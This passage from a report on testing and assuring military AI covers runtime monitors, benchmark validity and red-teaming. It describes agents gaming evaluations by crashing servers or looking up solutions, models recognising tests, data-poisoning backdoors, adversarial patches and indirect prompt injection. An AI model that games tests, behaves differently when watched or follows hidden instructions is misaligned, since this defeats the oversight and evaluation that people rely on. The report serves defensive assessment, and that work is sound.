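Most of the skill goes into the switching rule. Suppose a drone must stay above 100 metres. It is diving at speed v, the fallback can slow the dive by r metres per second every second, the system takes t seconds to react, and the altimeter may be wrong by e metres. The fallback has to take over when the altimeter shows

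100 + v²/(2r) + vt + e.

If the drone is diving at 20 metres per second, with r = 5, t = 0.5 and e = 5, it needs 40 metres to stop descending, plus 10 for the delay and 5 for altimeter error. Added to the 100-metre minimum altitude, this puts the switch at 155 metres. At half the speed, the switch comes at 120 metres. A careful designer adds a little more in case the controller steepens the dive during the half-second delay.

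The engineers then have to prove that the fallback can keep the drone above 100 metres from every state the monitor permits. The proof involves some physics and a short program, but not the neural network. The developer can therefore retrain the network every month without redoing the proof, provided the airframe, the sensors and the fallback stay the same, which solves part of the retraining problem. An assessor can also reasonably base a strong prior on a safety system this simple and separate.

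The National Academies endorse a call for "run-time monitoring of operational behavior" in military AI, partly because there is little theory of how models behave when their data are corrupted. But monitors also need good data. If an enemy feeds a drone a false altitude, the monitor will apply its rule correctly to that false altitude. Some situations also have no safe fallback. A quadcopter can stop and hover, but a fixed-wing drone in a narrow valley can't, so its monitor has to act before the drone enters the valley.

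### The ground-collision system and the X-62A

The US Air Force has long used this method to protect human pilots. In 2014 it began fielding the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on its F-16 fighters. In this case the "complex controller" is the pilot, who may be disoriented, distracted or unconscious. The system carries a digital map of the terrain and continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began an emergency recovery immediately. When that path is about to come within a safety margin of the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at about five times the force of gravity, and then returns control to the pilot.

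The designers of the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system ranked preventing crashes third, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way, because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose and would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. The system therefore waits until almost the last moment to act, and the pilot can override it. In 2016 a student pilot training in Arizona passed out during a hard turn, and the F-16 dived until the system recovered it. The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots. This is unusually good evidence, because there is little doubt that a diving aircraft with an unconscious pilot would crash. However, the system only prevents collisions with the ground, and it would not react to a ridge missing from its map.

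The X-62A extends the idea to learned controllers. It is a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force's test pilot school uses to imitate other aircraft, and it already had monitors that take control from experimental software when the aircraft nears preset limits. Between December 2022 and September 2023, the Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, flew it with controllers that had learned air combat by trial and error in simulation. According to DARPA, the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Changing the software that quickly would be reckless if safety depended on each new version alone.

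The trials ended in mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a person, in which the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the AI off at any time, but DARPA reported that they never had to during the dogfights. The flights showed that learned controllers can fly close to other aircraft when monitors and alert pilots are ready to intervene. They provide much less evidence about flying without those pilots. Even if one unchanged version of the AI had flown all 21 flights without a failure, the zero-failure rule would exclude only failure rates above about 13% per flight.

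### Why "lawful target" is not a formula

All of these limits concern altitude, distance, speed, location or time, which instruments measure as numbers. An engineer can therefore write "stay above 100 metres" or "release no weapon outside this area or after 18:00" as a formula and have a monitor enforce it.

The laws of war allow attacks on enemy fighters and military objects, but not on civilians or on fighters who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. They also forbid attacks expected to cause excessive harm to civilians compared with the military advantage. To prove that a weapon attacks only lawful targets, an engineer would need a region X that contains exactly the sensor readings that come from lawful targets.

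A man with a rifle may be a soldier or a farmer guarding livestock, and the two can look identical from a drone. A network gives identical pictures the same answer, so it must be wrong about one of the men. A better network or faster proof software wouldn't change that, because the picture doesn't show which man is the soldier. More sensors and intelligence would separate some of these cases, but deciding whether the harm to civilians is excessive would still take judgement.

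An engineer could still prove that a weapon never fires when its recogniser outputs the label "ambulance". That proof is useful, but it doesn't protect an ambulance that the recogniser labels a lorry. A ban on strikes within 500 metres of any listed hospital has a similar gap, because field hospitals move and the list may be out of date. Such rules limit where and when a wrong judgement can kill someone, but they don't supply the judgement needed for the strikes they still allow.

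### Limits that ordinary code can put on agents

Developers can also apply runtime assurance to agentic systems, by monitoring their use of tools rather than a physical quantity such as altitude. An agent can affect the world only through its tools, which are the databases it can query, the messages it can send and the machines it can command. Developers can put a short conventional program between the agent and its tools to check each request and, as the fallback, refuse any that break a rule.

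Armed forces will soon need something like this. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, whose AI agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and offer commanders options. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and concluded that they cannot support broad claims about how such systems behave. If testing methods mature, they could support narrower claims, such as that a system obeys constraints a computer can enforce while the system runs.

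Three sorts of constraint are easy to write in ordinary code:

- Permissions list the tools and data an agent may use. An agent that drafts orders can have access to sensor reports and none to the system that transmits orders.
- Caps limit running totals, such as money spent, messages sent or interceptors assigned. The count has to cover every helper the agent creates, because ten helpers with a cap of ten interceptors each could assign a hundred.
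- Approval gates hold certain actions until an authorised person agrees. The code can check who approved, and that the action carried out is exactly the one that person saw.

Permissions also make testing easier. Richard and colleagues point out that agents may choose their tools while running and new subagents may join after certification, so the system in the field is no longer the one testers examined. With a fixed list of permissions, testers at least know what the agent could do, even if they can't predict what it will do.

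The code checks only the form of an action, not its merits. An agent with permission to draft orders can put the wrong coordinates in a draft, and a cap of one missile doesn't prevent that missile from hitting the wrong building. An agent allowed to run any program can do nearly anything, so narrow tools are much safer than general ones. Harm can also come from combining two actions that are each acceptable alone. An agent may need to read secret files and also to message an ally, but it shouldn't message the ally after reading the files. Code can enforce this by disabling the message tool once the agent has opened a secret file, but only if someone anticipated the combination.

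The checking program must run where the agent cannot alter it, and testers need to attack it deliberately to find out whether a capable agent can get round it. An approval gate has a further weakness because it guarantees only that an officer pressed a button. Testing whether the officer had the time and information to decide requires experiments with real operators.

Refusing a request can be unsafe. Suppose an agent moves one radar out of position and then asks to move another into its place, but the second request exceeds a cap. The code refuses it, as designed, which leaves a gap in the air defences. Designers can avoid this by making the code check the two moves together and approve both or neither.

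## Laboratory tests of models

Developers mostly use benchmarks to test whether a model distinguishes tanks from lorries or summarises an intelligence report correctly, since neither a proof nor a safety limit can show this. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Benchmarks are cheap to run and repeatable, so a buyer can compare dozens of models on the same questions.

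*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for a phenomenon, the ability people care about. In GSM8K, a popular benchmark, the task is to solve school mathematics problems, the metric is the share of answers that exactly match the key, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. A score of 95% shows that a model can solve such problems. Claiming that it reasons well requires further evidence, and claiming that it could plan a supply convoy requires even more.

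### What an alarm from an image recogniser means

The image recogniser in the earlier example found 90 of 100 tanks and also marked 30 lorries as tanks, so its recall was 90% and its precision was 75%. If the test set contained 1,000 lorries, the recogniser's false-alarm rate, the share of lorries it marked as tanks, was 3%.

Now a drone carries the same recogniser over a road far behind the front, where 10 tanks pass among 10,000 lorries. The recogniser finds 9 of the tanks and marks 300 lorries as tanks, so only 9 of its 309 alarms are real. Its recall and false-alarm rate are the same as before, but its precision has dropped from 75% to 3% because the base rate, the share of vehicles that are tanks, is lower.

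| Place | Tanks | Lorries | Tanks marked | Lorries marked as tanks | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 100 | 1,000 | 90 | 30 | 75% |
| Road behind the front | 10 | 10,000 | 9 | 300 | 3% |
| Armoured column | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 3 | 99.7% |

A simple formula connects the three rows:

odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × (recall / false-alarm rate)

For this recogniser the ratio is 0.9/0.03, or 30. On the road, the odds that a passing vehicle is a tank are 1 to 1,000. An alarm raises those odds to 30 to 1,000, a probability of about 3%. To restore 75% precision on the road, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 3% to 0.03%. Under the zero-failure rule, proving that rate would take about 10,000 pictures of lorries without a false alarm. The developer could also raise precision by setting the recogniser to mark only the vehicles it scores highest,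 but it would then miss more tanks.

Buyers therefore need the recall and the false-alarm rate separately, and an estimate of the base rate where they plan to use the system. A single accuracy figure, such as the 60% that *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) quotes for Maven in 2024, doesn't show any of these. Software that never marked anything as a tank would be 99.9% accurate on the road, but it would miss every tank.

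### Knowing a rule and following it

For language models, drawing a claim from a test score usually takes more inference. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war and the US military's rules of engagement and ethics regulations. One question describes an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians but bring a significant military advantage, and asks what the main constraint is. The correct answer is the rule against excessive harm and a duty to take feasible precautions. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, both first released in 2024, tied for the best score at 95.4%. The worst model scored 81.1%, and guessing among three options would give about 33%.

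These scores are good evidence that the models can pick the rule out of a list. But an officer would have to decide whether 15 deaths are excessive for this particular target, which the question doesn't test. The average also includes questions that have little to do with combat, such as what an ethics official should do when another office asks about a general's financial disclosure.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the real task by giving nine models 136 scenarios adapted from conflicts since 1945 and scoring the actions they recommended. The best closed models mostly stayed within the law, but models small enough to fit on a battlefield computer had legal violation rates of nearly 70%. The small models in the multiple-choice test had picked the right rule more than 80% of the time. The two studies used different models and scoring, so they aren't directly comparable,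 but the results suggest that models' knowledge of the rules is a poor predictor of whether they will follow them.

Li and colleagues also found that performance fell sharply when they compressed the models to save memory or removed information from the scenarios. A high score for the full model on a company's servers is therefore weak evidence of how the compressed copy on a vehicle will perform. Asking models to reason step by step before answering reduced violations.

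Most military benchmarks test knowledge, which is easier to score. *SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026), a project of two South Korean universities and the defence company Hanwha Systems, tests models on doctrine and defence news. *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025) presents a small model trained on 1.6 million military records. The model matched or beat GPT-5 in nearly every comparison on four military tests, but its developers also wrote the tests.

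Many tests outside the military also give weak support for the claims based on them. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. Most defined the ability being tested, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 27% took at least some of their questions from convenient sources. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam for people without calculators. The exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score doesn't predict how a model will handle harder numbers. The review covers papers up to 2024, and practice may have improved since.

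*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses two checks from psychology. Tests of the same ability should rank models similarly, and tests of different abilities should not agree so closely that they seem to measure the same thing. Running the same models through both legal tests above would be an easy way to apply the first check.

How testers count refusals can change a score as much as which questions they ask. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refuses some science questions under the company's safety policies. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the model scored 93.18% on a set of graduate-level science questions when testers had an older model answer the refused questions, and 55.56% when they counted refusals as failures. An army that would run the model without a backup model needs the second number. Johns and colleagues found that some models also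 refused military questions about weapons control, apparently because of words like "engage".

### Leaked answers and shortcuts

Developers train language models on much of the public internet, so a model may have seen a benchmark's questions and answers before the test. Bean and colleagues think this is likely even when developers act in good faith. They point out that models did significantly worse on new problems similar to those in the maths benchmark GSM8K, as one would expect if the models had partly memorised the originals.

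Li and colleagues screened their war scenarios for memorised text. They gave each model the beginning of a scenario and checked whether the model continued with the historical record. They then ran a statistical test for memorisation and threw out every scenario that failed either check. The statistical test needs the probabilities that a model assigns to each word, so they could run it only on open models and not on the closed models, which did best.

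Keeping the questions secret, as the Pentagon's testing manual requires, is a more dependable solution. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a voluntary programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen. According to Defense One (2026), the programme will start with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

Keeping a test secret doesn't stop agents from finding shortcuts while taking it. In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman, of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), searched the centre's own test logs for cheating. Some agents had looked up solutions online. Others, asked to repair a program, had installed a newer version that already contained the repair. In one set of hacking tests, agents were supposed to exploit a particular flaw in a server, but in at least 4.8% of the logs they crashed the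 server instead, and the scoring program accepted this. On two other benchmarks, each kind of cheating appeared in at least 0.1% to 0.3% of logs. These rates are low, but a tester who reads only the scores would not detect the cheating.

### Running the same test twice

A language model normally picks each word partly at random, so it can succeed at a task once and fail the next time. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this variation in coding agents by running each one ten times on the same 500 software-repair tasks, for 60,000 attempts in all. The share of tasks an agent solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst runs. Setting the randomness to zero didn't remove the variation, because the computers that run the models also introduce small differences. Two runs often diverged within the first few per cent of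 the text and ended up trying different solutions.

One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks in an average run. Over five attempts at each task, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time. The 52.9% figure may matter most to a programmer who can check the result and try again. A headquarters that acts on the first answer should expect a success rate of 34.4%, and can rely on the agent for only about 15.5% of the tasks.

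Variation of this size makes small improvements hard to detect. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an estimate from the same experiment that detecting a two-point gain takes about nine runs and detecting a one-point gain takes 36. Large differences are more consistent across runs. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) ran eight agents three times each, and the top two and the last kept their ranks every time, although individual scores varied.

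Even a model that always gave the same answers would have an uncertain score, because the benchmark contains only a sample of the possible questions. With 519 questions, a score of 95% has a margin of error of about two percentage points. In 2026, NIST published a statistical method for estimating a model's accuracy on the wider class of questions as well as on those in the benchmark. In an earlier review by Bean and colleagues, only 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

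Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes a study of 14 models over more than 500 benchmark runs. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability, measured by consistency, robustness and predictability, improved only marginally. Agents often handled tool crashes well but failed when someone rephrased a request. This weakness is worrying for a military staff, where many people will word the same order differently.

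More recent models look steadier. *cua-speedrun* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 computer tasks five times each. The model fully solved 42 tasks every time, never fully solved six, and had mixed results on only two. Failures confined to the same tasks are easier to work around, because users can learn which tasks to avoid. Still, by the zero-failure rule, five successes in five attempts rule out only a failure rate above about 45% on that task. Google DeepMind has also built a test of how often models answer easy questions correctly on every attempt. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the best score, 92.4%, belongs to another company's model.

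### Invented facts

Language models sometimes make up facts and state them as fluently as true ones, which researchers call hallucination. In an intelligence summary, an invented unit or missile could mislead everyone who reads it. Kane and Chaudhry, writing about the Pentagon in August 2026, quoted results from *HalluLens* (2025), in which leading models hallucinated on roughly 27% to 85% of short factual questions and, when asked about things that don't exist, invented answers up to 94% of the time. But this benchmark dates from April 2025, when the leading models included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, so the figures don't describe the models that the Pentagon can buy now.

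Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a more current test, asks factual questions and allows models to decline. Its main index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a wrong answer scores worse than declining. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% right and an index of 67, so it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and declined or only partly answered the remaining 9%. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, got 67% right and about 24% wrong.

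One new version halved the share of wrong answers, but when Fable 5.2 didn't have the right answer, it still gave a wrong one more than half the time. The questions also differ from those in HalluLens, so the difference between the two sets of figures doesn't measure progress.

A low hallucination rate can mislead as well. Artificial Analysis defines this rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model didn't get right. Earlier in 2026, the lowest rate it listed was 1%, for a tiny model called MiniCPM5-1B. A model that small can answer few of the questions correctly, so it must have declined to answer nearly all of them, which avoids false answers but makes it useless to an analyst.

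The wording of a question also affects how much a model invents. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked six older open models about made-up concepts. The models hallucinated 33.4% of the time when asked what a concept meant, but 16.2% when asked whether it existed. An analyst who asks for the range of a missile implies that the missile is real. It would be safer to ask first whether any source mentions it.

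Progress has been slower on some tasks. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested how often five models invent the names of software packages when writing code. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named didn't exist, and the best of the five models did no better than the best model of 2024. All five were mid-sized or older models, not today's leaders, but armed forces often choose such models because they are cheaper to run.

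### Models that recognise a test

A test result is a poor guide to a model's behaviour in service if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 language models 746 records of conversations and agent sessions and asked which came from tests and which from real use. It scored each model by the probability that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three closed families scored highest in its family.

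This measures what models can do when asked, not whether they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it took covert actions, and a later one in which similar changes had little or no effect on the answers of open reasoning models. A model's written reasoning isn't conclusive either, because the model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studied the internal activity of six open models and found that all of them distinguish tests from real use at some stage of processing.

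*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment, meaning whether it pursues the goals its developers intend, because the model seemed to recognise the test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety scores can become optimistic upper bounds when models recognise tests.

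A model that mistakes a real crisis for an exercise could do more harm in a war than one that makes the opposite mistake. Models may behave badly in simulations because they treat their actions there as having no consequences, so such a model might recommend strikes that it would otherwise advise against. Militaries design exercises to resemble real operations, which makes this confusion plausible, though none of these studies tested for it. Testers can at least build their questions from records of real staff work and report how easily models recognise each test.

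### A test system that any model can plug into

Model evaluation is still immature. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed failures of their test environments in July 2026, and METR, an independent evaluator, published an investigation of OpenAI's case in August. Richard and colleagues see the disclosures as signs that testing is still largely ad hoc, without settled standards or engineering principles. If the companies that know these models best can't yet run tests securely, a defence ministry should check how a test was run before relying on its result.

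To standardise testing, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies in March 2026 for an "evaluation harness", software that sends any model the same tasks, records what it does and scores the results. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’* (2026) reports that the request, called MYSTIC DEPOT, requires the harness to work on classified networks and on computers with no outside connection, simulate failing communications, and launch automated attacks on the model. The agencies also asked for new benchmarks that are written for government work and hard to game. Peck's *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026) adds that the system should compare people alone, AI alone and the two together, and should not favour any vendor.

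A common harness would let testers compare models under identical conditions and rerun every test when a vendor updates a model. But it cannot make up for a bad benchmark, so the harder half of the request is writing tasks that predict how a model will perform in a real headquarters. Companies had 13 days to respond to the request.

CAISI is writing voluntary guidance on how to run such tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft in January 2026 that covers three stages: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that CAISI had still published only a draft.

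The Princeton researchers told NIST that the draft focuses too much on capability. They want evaluators to run each task several times, reword the instructions, prompt models to rate their confidence, and report the worst failures as well as the average. They also want evaluators to state in their reports whether a person will check the output. An agent that is right 90% of the time may be good enough to assist an analyst but not to work alone.

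NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement, published advice on automated tests in July. The advice does not cover red-teaming and refers readers elsewhere for the special problems of testing agents, although armed forces will need both kinds of test.

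## Testing by attack

Benchmarks mostly show how a model performs when nobody is trying to make it fail. In a war somebody will be trying, so testers also have to attack the system themselves. They can aim at any of the three things that AI security protects, which are confidentiality, integrity and availability:

- A military loses confidentiality when the enemy recovers a crashed drone, copies its image recogniser and works out which vehicles the recogniser misses.
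- It loses integrity when an enemy agent at a labelling company marks photographs of missile launchers as buses, and the recogniser learns to do the same.
- It loses availability when the enemy floods a headquarters network with junk traffic and the targeting software stops receiving drone video.

AI is software, so ordinary hacking works on it. Four other classes of attack exploit how models learn and process input: inputs that deceive a recogniser, corrupted training data, hostile instructions hidden in text, and theft or copying of the model.

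### Deceiving a recogniser

An attacker who has a copy of a recogniser can calculate how each dot of a printed pattern affects the recogniser's confidence that a vehicle is present. A computer then adjusts the pattern little by little to lower that confidence. To make the pattern work outdoors, the computer does this across many simulated angles, distances and kinds of light.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tried this on cars seen from above. They had full access to the recogniser, which used an older design called YOLOv3. They compared a large poster on the car's roof with long strips laid on the ground around it. On screen the strips worked better, cutting the recogniser's confidence by 86%, against 73% for the poster. Testing only on screen would have led an army to prepare for the wrong attack, because the ranking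 reversed when Woo and Lee printed the patterns and filmed real cars from about 40 metres up. The poster then cut confidence by 66% to 80%, and the strips by only 25% to 57%.

Some of the drop in accuracy came from merely covering the roof. In the on-screen tests, the designed poster cut the recogniser's accuracy score from 56% to 6%, but a random pattern cut it to 20%. The outdoor evidence is also limited, because the 7,351 frames of video showed only three cars.

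Other patterns lost much more of their effect outside the laboratory. For *APRICOT*, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) gave 60 printed patterns to 20 volunteers, who took 1,011 photographs of them in public places. Each pattern was designed to make a recogniser report a particular object that wasn't there, such as a person or a suitcase. In the best pairing of patterns and recogniser, the recogniser reported the intended object 50% of the time on screen but 17% of the time in the photographs. Part of the drop is due to size, since the patterns filled 5% to 25% of the on-screen images but typically about 2% of the photographs. The same patterns still made the recogniser report some false object in 43% of the photographs.

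Attacks on complete products have succeeded even less often. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, put stickers on road signs to hide them from four models of car on sale in the United States. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the stickers using publicly available sign recognisers. Only 2 of the 30 combinations of car, sign and attack worked, a success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks.

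One likely reason is that once a car has recognised a sign, it keeps the sign in memory until it has driven past, so a sticker has to prevent recognition at every moment when the car could recognise the sign. When Wang and colleagues took this into account, the apparent success rates of some attacks fell from about 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the recogniser. Memory makes the opposite attack easier, because the car has to recognise a fake sign only once. If a targeting system uses memory in the same way, it may be hard to hide a launcher from it but easy to deceive it with a decoy.

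Still, the attacks that did work on the commercial cars worked every time. An enemy needs only a method that works on the drone overhead, even if it fails on other drones.

### Poisoned training data

In a poisoning attack, the attacker plants examples in the training data. The aim is often to create a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Language models are exposed to poisoning because developers train them on text from the public web, where anyone can publish.

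Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. One earlier experiment poisoned 0.1% of the data. At that rate, an attacker would have to plant about 155,000 documents of typical length to poison a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 poisoned training documents were enough to make models of every size tested produce gibberish after a trigger. With 100 documents, none of the models did. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training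 set. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and random gibberish. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its data.

The same was true of fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers teach a model how to behave. Souly and colleagues trained a model to refuse harmful requests unless the request included a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

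Ordinary testing is almost useless against a good backdoor. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks. If the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possible triggers, and a tester who tried a million a day would need about 2,700 years to test them all.

Souly and colleagues did not show that a pretraining backdoor survives everything a developer does to a model before release. Further training on clean data gradually weakened one of their backdoors. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning about 90 of the examples that teach a model to refuse (2% of them) gave the attack a success rate of over 90%, but later clean training on people's preferences between answers disabled the backdoor. However, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which deliberately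 trained backdoors survived clean safety training. Producing gibberish is also much simpler than misreporting one regiment's position, and nobody knows whether the harder behaviour would take more poisoned documents.

Knowing where the data came from may therefore be more useful to a military than testing the finished model. Defenders have one advantage, as Souly and colleagues point out, because the poisoner has to act first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the model.

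### Instructions hidden in text

A language model receives its instructions and the material it is given to read as one stream of text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. If an agent is summarising captured documents and one of them contains an instruction for any AI reading it to leave out a certain brigade, the agent may obey. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. It can also damage confidentiality, if the instruction is to send the agent's files somewhere, or availability, if the instruction is to stop work.

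Intelligence work is unusually exposed to this attack because much of it is reading what the enemy wrote. Richard and colleagues note that agents also choose their own sources as they work. Testers therefore can't check in advance everything an agent will read.

A success rate for such attacks means little without the number of attempts. If a hidden instruction works once in 100 attempts, and the attempts are independent, an enemy who plants ten has about a 10% chance that at least one works. The chance rises to 63% with 100 attempts and 95% with 300. The attempts won't be fully independent, since an agent that ignores an instruction once will probably ignore it again, but the enemy can reword it. Testers should therefore report how often attackers succeed within one, ten and 100 attempts.

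Testers can also assume the attack will succeed. They let a red team issue commands in the agent's place, as if the model had been completely deceived, and record what damage the permissions, caps and approval gates still allow. The result doesn't depend on how easily the current model is deceived, so it stays valid when the vendor replaces the model.

### Theft and copying

An enemy can steal a model by taking the file that holds its parameters. An enemy who can only question the model can train another model to imitate its answers, which is called distillation. The White House has told defence and intelligence agencies to help American companies resist "malicious distillation attacks", including through joint red-team exercises. Attackers may also try to recover the training data from the model, which could reveal what a country's satellites have photographed.

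A stolen copy also helps the thief fool the original system, because the thief can perfect a pattern in private. How much it helps depends on the recogniser. In on-screen tests by Braunegg and colleagues, patterns designed for one recogniser made it detect the intended object 50% of the time, compared with 37% for a second recogniser and 4% for a third. Testers could measure the danger for a particular system by training imitations on more and more of its answers and recording when patterns designed on the imitations begin to fool the original.

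### DARPA's two programmes

DARPA has run one programme to build defences against these attacks and another to find out how well the attacks work in the field. It created the first, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), to produce defences against broad categories of attack, because existing ones protected only against "specific, pre-defined" attacks (DARPA, 2019).

GARD's most visible results are tools for testing. DARPA's *GARD* lists Armory, a virtual testbed for trying out defences; a toolbox of known attacks and defences; the collection of photographed patterns by Braunegg and colleagues; and a set of "test dummies", which are sample defences to practise on. As the programme was winding down, DARPA's Matt Turek said it had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and passed some to the Pentagon's AI office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield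 military AI systems from trickery* (2024). Turek gave no figures for how well these defences withstand new attacks, so they are harder to verify as an achievement than the tools.

The second programme is Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). In a document of the same name, its manager, Bastian (2025), told potential contractors that nobody had practically demonstrated attacks on AI in operational settings, and that nobody was red-teaming military AI under such conditions. SABER is to build a model red team that combines printed patterns and other physical tricks with hacking, jamming and attacks on the AI itself.

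The plan has two nine-month exercises. In the first, the red team tries to slow a self-driving ground vehicle crossing rough terrain. In the second, it tries to make a drone fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. The team can attack at eight points, including the landscape in front of the sensors, the database of training pictures and the feed into the finished model. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian said that earlier work had been "overly focused on the model".

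DARPA will score the red team with a formula:

R = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, on a common scale, and the θs are weights that sum to 1. A higher R means a more effective red team. DARPA wants R to rise 40% above its starting value by the end of each exercise.

Suppose the three weights are equal and an attack halves the vehicle's speed, so P is 0.5, T is 0.6 and C is 0.7. Then R is 1.67. If the team learns to prepare the same attack in half the time, R rises by 20% to 2.0, although the vehicle is no slower than before. R is a sensible measure of a red team, since an enemy also cares about time and cost, but a buyer who wants to know how secure the vehicle is should ask for P separately.

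SABER leaves out language models, so it does not test attacks that use hidden instructions. It is also unclear how much the public will learn from it. One contractor, Kitware (2026), announced its two-year contract only in May. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) requires contractors to get approval before they publish anything.

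### What a failed attack proves

A successful attack proves that the tested version has a weakness under the test conditions. If the red team's attacks fail, that is much weaker evidence that the version is secure, and its strength depends on how likely the team was to find a weakness if one existed.

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that a recogniser has a serious weakness. A strong red team, which would find such a weakness 90% of the time, attacks and finds nothing. The chance that the weakness exists falls to 9%:

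(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.09

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a system has a particular weakness, and a team that would find it only 20% of the time finds nothing. The chance that the weakness exists falls only to 44%, so the assessor has learned almost nothing. A stronger team that found nothing would also write "no weaknesses found" in its report. A report therefore has to state who the attackers were, what access they had and how long they worked, so that readers can judge how strong the team was.

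Testers can estimate how well a team finds weaknesses by planting some. If a colleague hides ten backdoors in copies of a model and the team finds only two, then finding none in the real model is weak evidence that it has none. The evidence is stronger if the team finds nine, though an enemy may hide a backdoor better than a colleague does.

The zero-failure rule doesn't apply here, because 299 variations on one method are not a random sample of what an enemy might think of.

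### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

The easiest way to test by attack is to run a stored library of known attacks, such as GARD's toolbox. Testers can repeat it on every retrained version and compare the results. But a system can pass because its developers prepared for those particular attacks. *AdvSerial* (2026) shows that testing only with older attacks can also make a system look safer than it is. Three newer recognisers still found more than 95% of the people in view when tested with several older patterns, which had been designed on a 2016 recogniser. A new pattern designed on the same 2016 recogniser cut that to 64% for one of the newer recognisers and 67% for another.

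An adaptive attacker studies the defence itself. Braunegg and colleagues trained a detector to spot printed patterns. It worked well when they knew how the attacker made the patterns, but they considered such defences insufficient in the long run because new attacks may look different. If a detector looks for garish colours, the attacker can generate a pattern that resembles rust or foliage. This may weaken the pattern, and the test should measure by how much.

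A fair test of a defence gives the red team a full description of it and time to design attacks against it, because the defender has to commit to a design before the enemy chooses an attack. A mathematical certificate can rule out successful attacks in advance, but only for the small changes it covers.

### How much access an enemy will have

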